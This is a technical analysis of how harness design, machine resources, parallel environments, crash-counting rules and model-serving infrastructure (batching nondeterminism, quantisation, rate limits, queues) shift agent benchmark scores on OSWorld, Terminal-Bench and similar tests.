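A shared harness may suit one model better than another. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the names and format of the mouse and keyboard commands. GPT-5.4 averaged 65.6% with GPT-style commands and 63.6% with Claude-style commands. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 72.5% with Claude-style commands and 71.7% with GPT-style commands. Claude's difference is small enough to be chance, but GPT's is several times its standard error. Both models also made more formatting errors with the other model's commands, such as requesting a triple-click that the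 harness did not offer. Using GPT-style commands for both models would therefore have narrowed Claude's lead by 2 or 3 points compared with using Claude-style commands for both.

Giving each model its best harness avoids this bias and is closer to what customers use. But the more harnesses a laboratory tries while looking for the best one, the more its highest score benefits from luck. The models may also end up with different tools, and if one can run code and another can't, the difference in their scores no longer reflects the models alone.

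In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues ran each of the four models in its own company's harness, but turned off features such as web search and memory and gave every model the same desktop tools and step limit. They then repeated the comparison with a second set of tools.

| Model and effort | CUA Driver | Hybrid Computer Use | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 68.7% | 71.6% | 2.9 |
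| Grok 4.7, extra high | 67.9% | 74.7% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 62.3% | 65.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 54.7% | 67.6% | 12.9 |

Even when the models used the same tools, their ranking depended on which tools those were. GPT-5.4 led Gemini by 7.6 points with CUA Driver and trailed it by 2.0 with Hybrid Computer Use. Most of Gemini's gain came from tasks on which it had run out of steps with CUA Driver, so the step limit contributed to the reversal. Claude and Grok also changed places, but they had been less than a point apart with CUA Driver.

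Claude and Grok each beat GPT-5.4 and Gemini with either set of tools. Another laboratory is more likely to reproduce that result than the order within each pair. However, the result applies only to these effort levels, and Claude was running at its lowest.

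## How containers, machine resources and parallel environments affect the score

Another laboratory can copy the model, the harness and every setting described so far and still get a lower score because its computer is slower. Desktop agents are especially sensitive to this because the harness takes each screenshot after a fixed wait, even if the application has not finished responding.

Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Windows AgentArena* that researchers can speed up a physics simulator's clock but not a desktop's, because an operating system runs many processes at once, each at its own pace, with no single clock to adjust. Teams that want faster results instead run more desktops in parallel, which can slow each one down.

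### How a crowded server can make a task fail

Heron's laboratory gives each of its 16 desktops 4 processor cores on a 64-core server, so they rarely compete for processor time. If a second laboratory ran the same 16 desktops on a 32-core server, each would get the equivalent of 2 cores whenever all of them were busy. They would also compete for the disk.

Desktops running in parallel aren't all busy most of the time, because each has little to do while it waits for the planner's response. But bursts of work can overload the machine they share. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which tests agents on simulated computer networks, reports that each parallel worker needed only 0.3 to 0.5 GB of memory, so a machine with 8 virtual processors and 16 GB had enough memory for about 25 to 45 workers. When several workers rebuilt their networks at once, however, processor load limited the practical number to about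 4 to 6.

A desktop benchmark has a similar burst when a batch of tasks starts, because every virtual machine boots and opens its applications at the same time. The setup scripts run during this burst, and some of them depend on precise timing. In the LibreOffice task described earlier, a late start leaves the cursor on the wrong line. The user wants an image copied "to where my cursor is located", but the evaluator checks for it on the ninth line, so an agent that inserts it at the cursor may still fail.

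This kind of failure may not produce an error message, so in the results it can look like a mistake by the agent. XLANG Lab found such setup failures in several tasks and changed the function that opens files so that the script waits for the file to open before continuing.

Slow applications can also mislead the agent during the task. Suppose a menu opens in one second on an idle server and in four on a crowded one, and the harness waits three seconds before taking a screenshot. On the crowded server, the screenshot won't show the menu, so the planner may click again and close the menu just after it opens. Even when a repeated action has no effect on the application, it uses one of the agent's steps.

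The delays also count against any time limit. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 900 seconds for each of 28 tasks in Windows business software. An agent that needs 50 steps of 12 seconds each would finish in 600 seconds, but if a crowded server added 7 seconds to every step, it would need 950 seconds and run out of time.

Developers who run many desktops at once have encountered several of these problems. *ComputerRL* (2025), a system for training computer-use agents, describes OSWorld's virtual machines as "unstable under high concurrency", with slowdowns, freezes and lost network connections. *OSGym* (2025) runs 128 virtual machines per server, which exceeds Linux's default limits on resources such as open files and causes silent failures. Its developers raised those limits and added a check that stops a new machine from starting if less than 10% of the server's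 memory or less than 8 GB is free. The check also reserves memory for machines that are still starting, because otherwise a burst of launches could all pass it together.

Containers without a full virtual machine inside compete for the same resources. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) compared Docker with a lighter way of isolating coding tasks and found contention and longer delays with both methods at 256 parallel environments per server. These reports show that crowding causes slowdowns and crashes, but they don't measure how many points an agent loses.

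### From one server to fifty cloud machines

XLANG Lab changed OSWorld's infrastructure twice, partly because of these limits. It first distributed the benchmark as files for VMware, a commercial program that runs virtual machines. The lab found that VMware was too slow and used a large share of a personal computer's resources, and it became harder to download after Broadcom bought VMware's maker. In the summer of 2024, the lab added the Docker version, but the server's performance still limited the number of desktops it could run.

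Bonatti and colleagues had meanwhile moved their Windows benchmark to Microsoft's Azure cloud. They estimated that an agent typically needs 10 to 20 steps per task and 10 to 30 seconds per step, so running hundreds of tasks in sequence can take a day or more. They also said that a typical developer's machine can run only a few desktops at once. On Azure, they gave each worker its own cloud machine and could use up to one worker per task, which cut a full evaluation to as little as 20 minutes. XLANG Lab followed their example on Amazon's cloud, AWS, running up to 50 environments at a time.

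Separate cloud machines reduce the competition between desktops but introduce a new delay. AWS creates a new machine's disk from a stored copy and loads each piece of data only when a program first needs it. XLANG Lab found that LibreOffice therefore took a minute to open on first launch. An agent that takes ten seconds per step would see about six screenshots before the program opened. The team cut the disk image from 50 GB to 25 GB and adjusted the disk's speed settings. A laboratory that builds its own image could bring the delay back without noticing.

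The size of the cloud machine also varies. OSWorld's AWS instructions let users choose the machine type and give t3.medium (2 virtual processors and 4 GB of memory) as an example. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper used t3.2xlarge machines (8 virtual processors and 32 GB) or larger ones. XLANG Lab tuned the waits between actions separately for t3.medium and t3.large. A lab that switches to a smaller machine and keeps the old waits may therefore take its screenshots too early, even with only one desktop per machine.

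Parallel environments can also overload services outside the server. OSWorld's setup scripts used to download their starting files from Google Drive, which blocked downloads for everyone when it got too many requests. Desktops then couldn't get the files for their tasks. XLANG Lab moved the files to Hugging Face.

### What happens when screenshots come too early

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the effect of changing how soon the agent sees the result of an action. In most systems, including OSWorld, the result takes 2 to 3 seconds to arrive. When they timed OSWorld's software, a fixed wait took 2 seconds, and sending the action and retrieving the screenshot took most of the remaining 0.5 to 0.8 seconds.

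The faster system, FastCUA, has no fixed wait and prepares each screenshot in the background. The table adds timings and costs to the scores already given for GPT-6 Astra's five runs on each system.

| | Normal system | FastCUA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from action to screenshot | 2 to 3 seconds | 2 to 28 milliseconds |
| Mean score | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Tasks whose score varied between runs | 2 | 5 |
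| Rounds of actions per task | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Waiting time requested by the agent, per task | 1.1 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Total time per task | 89.5 seconds | 99.0 seconds |
| Model cost per task | $0.53 | $0.91 |

FastCUA saved about 12 seconds of machine time per task, but the model took 18 seconds longer. In one task, Astra opened the Save As dialog and received a screenshot taken before the dialog appeared. It requested another screenshot 5.8 seconds later and then continued normally. Waiting a tenth of a second might have been enough, but the model had not encountered such a fast desktop before.

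The difference in score is small enough to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 2.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest loss. Astra is also a strong model and had a limit of 500 steps. A weaker model might repeat its last action instead of asking for another screenshot, and the extra rounds would matter more with a 15-step limit.

FastCUA changed only what the agent saw after the task had started. An agent can recover from an early screenshot by looking again, but it cannot know that setup should have put the cursor on the ninth line. The stable score is therefore good evidence about the effect of early screenshots, but it provides no evidence about the effect of faulty setup.

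### Keystrokes that change before they reach the application

A virtual machine can deliver the wrong input even when it is fast enough. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran CUA-AutoDebug, the test suite that had revealed the harness faults, without a model by sending predefined actions straight to the virtual machine.

The researchers' catalogue had 100 inputs, consisting of clicks, drags, key presses and pieces of text. The system did not support six of them, and the researchers repeated each of the other 94 five times. When they sent the inputs through SSH, a remote login protocol, and PyAutoGUI, a Python library for controlling the mouse and keyboard, 83 passed and 11 failed.

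In five of the failures, accented letters or other characters missing from the keyboard map disappeared. Four involved special keys such as Menu and number-pad Enter. In another, the machine typed ">" when the agent had requested "<". In the last, the system replaced the name of a shell variable (a named value in the command line) with the file path it stood for. After Aggarwal and colleagues corrected the software, all 470 repetitions passed.

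Any of these faults could make a correct plan fail. If an agent types a spreadsheet formula that labels values below 10 as "low", and the "<" is entered as ">", the formula would label values above 10 instead. The agent might notice the wrong symbol in the next screenshot, retype it and get the same result. An agent that can edit the spreadsheet with code might avoid the keyboard, so the fault could also widen the score gap between agents with different tools.

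As with the harness faults, repeated runs would not reveal the problem. Two laboratories could each get stable scores that differ from the other's because only one had corrected its keyboard map.

### Anthropic's experiment with six resource settings

The best measurement of how machine resources affect scores comes from tests of coding agents. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task has a recommended amount of processor capacity and memory.

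Anthropic ran the benchmark's tasks in containers on its own cluster and found that its scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of machine errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The cause was how the cluster enforced the recommended amounts of machine resources.

A container system reserves an amount of memory for each container and kills the container if its memory use reaches a hard limit. Anthropic's cluster had set both values to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use was enough to end an attempt. The company that hosts the leaderboard's containers let them exceed the recommended amount briefly.

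Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. It gives error rates for three of the settings.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Equivalent per run of 89 tasks | Score compared with the strict limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | About 5 tasks | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 tasks | About 2 points higher, possibly chance |
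| No limit | 0.5% | One task every two runs | 6 points higher |

Between the strict limit and three times the recommended amount, the error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the score did not clearly improve (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Above three times the recommended amount, the error rate fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, those attempts would account for less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents using methods that the lower limits had prevented, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

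One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models first install a standard set of Python data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools and can succeed under the same limit. The limit can therefore change which model does better, as well as raise or lower every score.

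Anthropic also varied the memory on SWE-bench, running 227 problems ten times each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but five times the original amount raised them by only 1.54 points. A smaller effect than on Terminal-Bench would be expected, because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. The Terminal-Bench effect was in the same direction for other Claude models, but its size varied. Anthropic had not rigorously tested models from other companies.

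The 6-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). But Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs at each setting or a confidence interval, so the true effect could be noticeably larger or smaller.

It would also be a mistake to apply the same figure to OSWorld, because most desktop tasks involve editing documents or changing settings, which need much less memory than compiling a large program. The result is more relevant to desktop agents that can run code, since they can install packages or start heavy programs. Delays probably matter more on a desktop, where a screenshot may show an application that is still working. A terminal command normally returns when it has finished, so a slow machine mostly makes the run longer.

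### Finding a limit that doesn't affect the score

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved resources and the hard limit separately for each task. The gap between them should be large enough to prevent accidental crashes, but small enough that the agent scores about the same with either amount. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests a hard limit of three times the recommended amount, which removed almost two thirds of the infrastructure errors.

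It is hard to decide when two scores are about the same. A high p-value means that the experiment did not detect a difference, and an experiment with few runs can miss even a large one. A benchmark team should therefore decide in advance how big a difference it would accept, and then run enough attempts to detect a difference of that size.

In version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 of its 89 tasks, including eight that had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. The largest score improvement was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. That figure reflects all the corrections, including fixes to instructions that didn't match the tests, so it doesn't measure the effect of resources alone.

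In version 4.0, the maintainers applied Anthropic's method to time, processor capacity and memory. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose a reasonable setting that did not affect the scores. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration experiments.

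Terminal-Bench reports fewer timeouts and errors in version 4.0 than in 3.0. Most of the remaining errors occurred because a model refused the task or exceeded its output length limit. The maintainers also removed eight tasks and corrected 19 others in the same update, so the new resource limits may not explain the whole improvement.

Even an eight-hour limit was sometimes too short for Claude Sonnet 5, which used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A time limit that is generous for one model can therefore still restrict another. The maintainers treat any change to the agent's resources as a change to the test and require new runs before anyone compares old and new scores.

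XLANG Lab could use the same method for OSWorld by running each desktop alone on a powerful machine, reducing the processor capacity in stages until the scores fall, and publishing a minimum safely above that point. It would also have to test different wait times between actions, because a longer wait can compensate for a slower machine.

### Should a slow computer be part of the test?

One reasonable argument against testing agents on very powerful machines is that customers will run them on ordinary laptops, where programs take time to open and memory is limited. An agent that checks whether a window has appeared before clicking is better than one that assumes it has, and a very fast machine would hide the difference. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument and considers tight and generous resource limits equally legitimate if the limit is published.

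The argument works for a slow machine with a constant speed. On a crowded server, the speed changes from minute to minute with the load from other desktops. Two agents on the same server may face different delays, and an agent that opens many heavy programs can slow down its own other tasks. A laboratory that wants to test an agent's patience can delay the screen by a known amount, which another laboratory can copy.

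Faulty setup is harder to defend as realistic, because a real user knows where the cursor is before asking for help. If a slow program leaves the cursor on the wrong line during setup, the evaluator checks for something the agent wasn't asked to do.

### How to count a task that crashed

Some virtual machines will crash even in a well-equipped laboratory, and the score depends on how the laboratory counts those crashes. OSWorld's results script calculates the success rate from the tasks "actually attempted". The instructions explain this rule for laboratories that leave out the eight Google Drive tasks, but they don't specify whether a task counts as attempted if its virtual machine crashes halfway through.

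Suppose 12 of Heron's 361 tasks crash in one run because of machine errors, and Heron completes 218 of the other 349. The laboratory could report any of the following scores.

| Treatment of the 12 crashed tasks | Completed | Counted | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 218 | 361 | 60.4% |
| Leave them out | 218 | 349 | 62.5% |
| Retry them, and Heron completes 3 | 221 | 361 | 61.2% |
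| Retry them, and Heron completes 8 | 226 | 361 | 62.6% |

Counting crashed tasks as failures, instead of leaving them out, lowers the score by the share of tasks that crashed multiplied by the score on the rest. Here that is 3.3% of 62.5, or 2.1 points. It would be 3.6 points with the 5.8% error rate from Anthropic's strictest setting, and 0.3 points with the 0.5% rate.

Crashes are probably more common on tasks that run longer or open several applications, which also tend to be harder. Leaving out the crashed tasks would then make the remaining set easier. If crashes were random, leaving out these tasks would give the same average score as retrying them. Heron's score in the table would be 1.3 points too high if it could complete only three of the 12 crashed tasks.

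Even large companies can have trouble running every task in a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved. If a laboratory publishes which tasks are missing, others can at least compare models on the tasks that all of them attempted.

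Retrying infrastructure failures is usually the best choice because it keeps the full set of tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues did this in their main experiments, while an agent failure ended the attempt and counted towards the score. Reintjes and colleagues reran or excluded runs that failed because of the model provider's service or the infrastructure, and counted other unsuccessful runs as agent failures. All their published percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 28, which suggests that no task was missing from the final results.

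But a retry rule has to depend on the cause of the failure. A laboratory that can't tell crashes from mistakes might retry every failed task once. The agent described earlier, which always completes 195 tasks and completes another 61 half the time, would fail about 30 of those 61 on the first attempt and complete about 15 of those 30 on the second. Its average score would rise from 62.5% to 66.7% even if nothing had crashed.

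A crash can result from both the agent's decision and the size of the machine, as when an agent opens a huge image and the desktop runs out of memory. Retrying the task on the same machine gives the agent a chance to choose a method that uses less memory, while retrying it on a larger machine changes the test. The laboratory could instead count the crash as a failure if the agent's own programs exceeded the published memory limit, and retry the task if the server ran out of memory because of other desktops. This would require recording the memory use of both the agent's programs and the server.

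These rules all miss faults that produce no error. When LibreOffice loads late and leaves the cursor in the wrong place, the task finishes normally and scores 0. A laboratory can detect this only by checking the starting state before the agent's first action, for example by reading the cursor's position or comparing the first screenshot with a reference image. If the check fails, the laboratory can restart the task before it knows how the agent would have done, so the retry can't favour a good result.

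### Measuring the effect of parallel environments

No published experiment appears to vary only the number of parallel environments on a desktop benchmark and report the scores. XLANG Lab says that machine performance correlates with results but gives no figure.

To measure how running desktops in parallel affects the score, a laboratory could run the same agent with 1, 8, 16 and 32 desktops on the same 64-core server, giving each desktop 4 virtual cores and 8 GB of memory. The server would have enough cores for 16 desktops but only half of those needed for 32. It would need at least 256 GB of memory, plus some for its own software, so that a memory shortage did not affect the result. The laboratory should run an open-weight model on separate machines with plenty of spare capacity, so that slower replies to 32 desktops do not distort the comparison.

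A good set of tasks would be the 295 from OSWorld that Aggarwal and colleagues judged not to need live websites. The laboratory should run the four settings in random order and report the scores before any retries. It should also record how long each application took to open and whether each task started correctly.

If the scores varied as much as those of the coding agents above, detecting a 2-point loss would again take about nine runs at each setting. Nine runs with a single desktop could take more than 90 hours, but several identical servers could share the work.

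A cheaper test would leave out the model. The laboratory could record the actions from successful attempts on an idle server, then replay them with the same waits while increasing the number of desktops running at once. Because the actions would be identical, any additional failures would come from the machines. The test would probably exaggerate the loss, since a live agent can retry when a window opens late, but it would show which tasks are most sensitive to timing.

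If scores fell with 32 desktops, the laboratory could run the same number on a server with 128 cores. If scores then recovered, that would suggest the desktops had been short of processor time. If they stayed low, the disk, the network or an operating system limit would be a more likely cause.

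## How the servers that run the models affect the score

Running more desktops in parallel also sends more requests to the planner and the grounding model. The servers that run these models can affect the score by returning a different answer to the same request, which can lead the agent to take a different action, or by returning the same answer more slowly, which leaves the agent less time to finish the task.

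### Why the same request can get a different answer

Computers round most numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model calculates the probability of each possible token from an enormous number of sums like this.

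The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Language models usually run on GPUs, chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine their partial results, which changes the order of the additions for the same request.

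Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), found that identical requests get different answers mainly because the server processes each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the batch changes with traffic. The server would return the same answers if exactly the same requests arrived together again, but each user controls only their own request.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had instead attributed changes in the order of addition to how the GPU schedules its parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab argues that scheduling does not cause these changes in ordinary use of a language model. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical. The distinction matters because engineers can remove the effect of batch size with "batch-invariant" software, which always adds the numbers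 for a request in the same order.

Even at temperature 0, a tiny rounding difference can change a model's output by changing which of two nearly tied tokens is the most probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers differed from that word on.

### How much the answers and scores change

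Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 responses were the same.

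That experiment counted different texts, many of which may have been equally good, while Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores. They ran four small open models at temperature 0 on twelve setups, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the twelve setups, in points, for two of the models. BF16 and FP16 store each number in 16 bits, and FP32 uses 32. BF16, a common choice, keeps the fewest digits of the three.

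| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024, 30 maths problems | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500, 500 maths problems | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The 9.2 points amount to only about three AIME problems, since each is worth 3.3 points. On the 500-problem test, the same model's score had a standard deviation of only 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between setups. Using FP32 reduced that share to 2.2%.

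The DeepSeek model reasons at length before it answers, which gives it more chances to reach a near-tie between possible next tokens. The length of its answers also varied by thousands of tokens between setups. In a two-part desktop agent, the planner is therefore likely to vary more than the grounding model, which outputs only a pair of coordinates.

Token probabilities also tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. A laboratory that runs a team's code and weights on different GPUs may therefore get different answers.

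### Is identical output worth the cost?

Most desktop agents run at a temperature above 0, so their answers would vary even on a perfectly repeatable server. There is no obvious reason why rounding differences would make wrong answers more likely, so they should mostly change which tasks succeed in a given run and leave the average score about the same.

Yuan and colleagues tested the DeepSeek model on AIME problems at temperature 0.7. With 16 attempts at each problem, its average score under BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. With 64 attempts, the standard deviation was 0.4 points under BF16 and 0.7 under FP32, so the extra precision brought no visible benefit. The researchers recommend several sampled runs with error bars when resources allow, and FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature 0.

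Repeatable output also requires more computing resources. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. LayerCast, the researchers' compromise, stores the weights in 16 bits, converts them to 32 bits for each calculation, and needs 34% less memory than FP32. In the test by Thinking Machines Lab, vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally and 42 seconds with batch-invariant software.

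Batch-invariant software gives identical results only on the same type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes ReproFuse, a system that also gives identical results across different GPU types by building every calculation from one standardised arithmetic operation.

Repeatable serving would still leave desktop agents with the variation that comes from the screen, as in the temperature-0 tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues described earlier. It is probably more useful for debugging, because if a team replays saved screenshots after changing its harness, any new answer must come from the change.

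### The same weights in different software

Some differences between servers push the score in the same direction on every run, so averaging would not remove them.

The serving software is one source of variation in scores. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Pape and colleagues, who kept a model's weights, prompts, sampling settings, precision and hardware the same and changed only the program that ran it. Across five programs, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, differed by up to 16.6 points. Some of the causes were default settings that a user could correct, and others were numerical changes from methods that speed up serving. Even within one program, switching the component that handles attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) changed the text of 39 to 55% of answers.

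*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found differences, often of several points, but the models stayed in the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark, mainly because the gaps between their scores were large. Neither work measured desktop agents in these comparisons, so the size of the effect on OSWorld is unknown.

The weights may also differ without the user noticing. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) was designed to compare serving programs on identical weights, but one of them, Ollama, loads its own converted copy of the model. Any difference in Ollama's score could therefore come from the conversion, the software, or both.

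Many hosts quantise the model, storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4, to save memory and money. This changes the model, so it can lower the average score. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted in August 2025 that even knowing a host's quantisation may not be enough to predict how well the model performs there.

Tool calls are especially sensitive to the serving software. A harness can carry out a click only if the model's reply follows an exact format, which the model learned in training. The serving software must also present the available tools in the form the model was trained to read, using a file called a chat template. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to get the open model Kimi K2 to match the near-perfect tool calling of its official service, and advises users to download versions of the model with corrected chat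 templates. Two laboratories could therefore report the same model and serving program but get different numbers of malformed commands because their chat templates differ.

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, tests outside hosts for this reason. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* checks whether a host's copy of the model calls tools in the same situations as the official one and formats the calls correctly. The company reports significant differences between hosts.

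*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks that Moonshot AI released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The official service scored 91.0 on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and 78.8 on MMMU Pro Vision, which presents exam questions as images. A laboratory could run the same tests on its chosen host before starting OSWorld. Matching scores wouldn't guarantee the same desktop performance, but a score of 80 on OCRBench would strongly suggest a problem with the host.

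### How a queue can cut an attempt short

Suppose 50 environments share one grounding model. Each sends a request 10 seconds after it receives the previous reply, because the planner, the mouse action and the next screenshot together take that long. The grounding model takes 0.5 seconds per request. If no request has to wait for another, a step takes 10.5 seconds.

The 50 environments then send about 4.8 requests per second. Each replica can answer two per second, so four replicas can answer eight and requests rarely wait. A single replica can't keep up. It needs 25 seconds to answer one request from every environment, so each environment gets a reply only once every 25 seconds. In general, with N environments, R replicas, a pause of Z seconds between reply and request, and S seconds per request, the time per step is roughly

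max(Z + S, N × S / R)

| Grounding replicas | Requests answered per second, at most | Time per step | Steps possible in 1,800 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8 | 10.5 seconds | 171 |
| 2 | 4 | 12.5 seconds | 144 |
| 1 | 2 | 25 seconds | 72 |

If the benchmark allows 100 steps and 1,800 seconds per task, an agent with two or four replicas can use all 100 steps, but an agent with one replica runs out of time at step 72. The published settings would list a limit of 100 steps in either case.

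The loss depends on how many steps the agent needs. A task that takes 20 steps would finish in 500 seconds even with one replica. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about 5 points on OSWorld-Verified when its step limit rose from 50 to 100, so a similar agent might lose a few points if its attempts stopped at step 72.

Adding replicas shortens the time per step only up to a point. In this example, a second replica halves it, but going from four to eight would save almost nothing. With the same timings and only 16 environments, as in the hypothetical Heron's run, one replica would be enough. Savarese and colleagues had eight replicas for 48 environments, far more than these timings would require.

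The example is simplified, because a real server can answer several requests in one batch, each a little more slowly. A laboratory should therefore measure its server's capacity under load. *AgentPerfBench* (2026) does this by keeping a fixed number of requests in progress and sending a new one whenever one finishes. It reports capacity in requests per second because agents send long inputs and get short replies, and the usual measure, tokens written per second, leaves out the work of reading the input.

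Changing the number of replicas can also change the answers. With one replica, about 30 requests are waiting or in progress at any time, so the server can form larger batches, which change the order in which it adds numbers.

### Eight tasks on one model server

No published agent study seems to vary only the number of replicas. The closest experiment is in *AgBench* (Han and Saikumar, 2026), which kept one model server and increased the number of tasks sharing it from one to eight. The agents completed 60 tasks with commands and file tools instead of a mouse, and each task had a two-hour limit.

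The local model, Qwen3.8-27B, ran on the same RTX 5090 workstation as the tasks. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which they reached through a cloud service, and with a combination in which the cloud model directed the local one. The table gives the number of tasks completed in each of three runs.

| Model | One task at a time | Eight tasks at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
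| Local | 35, 35, 41 | 12, 12, 11 |
| Cloud | 50, 47, 49 | 48, 48, 43 |
| Cloud model directing the local one | 39, 38, 39 | 6, 6, 7 |

The agents' tools ran on the workstation in every case, so the cloud agent's loss measures the effect of crowding the workstation. On average, the cloud agent lost about two tasks and the local agent about 25, so most of the local agent's loss must come from sharing the model server.

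But the main cause of the loss was a lack of memory rather than waiting. A model server keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text it has already read. On this workstation, the cache held 65,536 tokens, which was the maximum for a single agent, but eight tasks running at once had to share it. In the original run with eight tasks at a time, 32 tasks ended with an error because the cache was full. A larger cache might have prevented most of the loss.

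On a second computer, with a slower chip but a cache eight times as large, these errors disappeared. The local agent still fell from 31 completed tasks to 22 when eight ran at once, and 20 tasks reached the two-hour limit. This is closer to the queue in the example above. But each setting had only one run, and repeated runs on the workstation differed by up to six tasks.

The combination of cloud and local models is the most relevant to desktop agents with a closed planner and a self-hosted grounding model. In 44 attempts from the original run with eight tasks on the workstation, the local model ran out of cache but the cloud model still submitted an answer, and the attempt ended with a wrong final result and no recorded memory error. In ten other tasks, the cloud model delegated work to the failing local model more than 100 times until the time ran out. Someone who looked only at the final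 results would probably blame the cloud model.

### Rate limits, retries and busy hours

A closed planner can create the same kind of queue. Its owner usually limits each customer's requests or tokens per minute and rejects any request above the limit. Fifty environments with a step time of 10.5 seconds send about 286 planner requests per minute. With a limit of 120 requests per minute, the average step would take at least 25 seconds, as it did with a single grounding replica.

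When a model call is rejected or times out, the harness normally waits and tries again. *PASTABench* (2026), an agent-safety benchmark, allows 180 seconds for each call to a hosted model and up to three retries, waiting longer before each retry. If all four tries timed out, a desktop agent with these settings would lose at least 720 seconds on one step, or 40% of an 1,800-second limit.

There is some direct evidence that rate limits lower scores. *ARE* (2025), which introduces a platform for testing agents, reports that closed models scored lower when run in real time on tasks that depend on timing, largely because the services often rejected requests for exceeding the limit. The paper does not include the scores because they could not be reproduced, so the size of the effect is unknown.

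Anthropic has noticed that pass rates on coding benchmarks vary with the time of day, and suggests that busy periods slow the model's replies. It calls this observation anecdotal and gives no figures. Anthropic recommends running public evaluations at several times and on several days to average out the differences.

Time limits can greatly affect scores on coding benchmarks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Allowing up to 32 times as long removed most of that gap, and reduced the gap with GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5.

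Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed both the time and memory limits on the previous version of the benchmark, and scores rose by roughly 5 to 10%. Neither experiment changed the speed of the servers. But slow replies count against the same time limit as a slow harness, so slow servers could plausibly lower scores by several points on a benchmark with tight limits.

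Readers often can't tell how tight the limits were. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), 47 of 61 entries for published evaluations gave no time limit.

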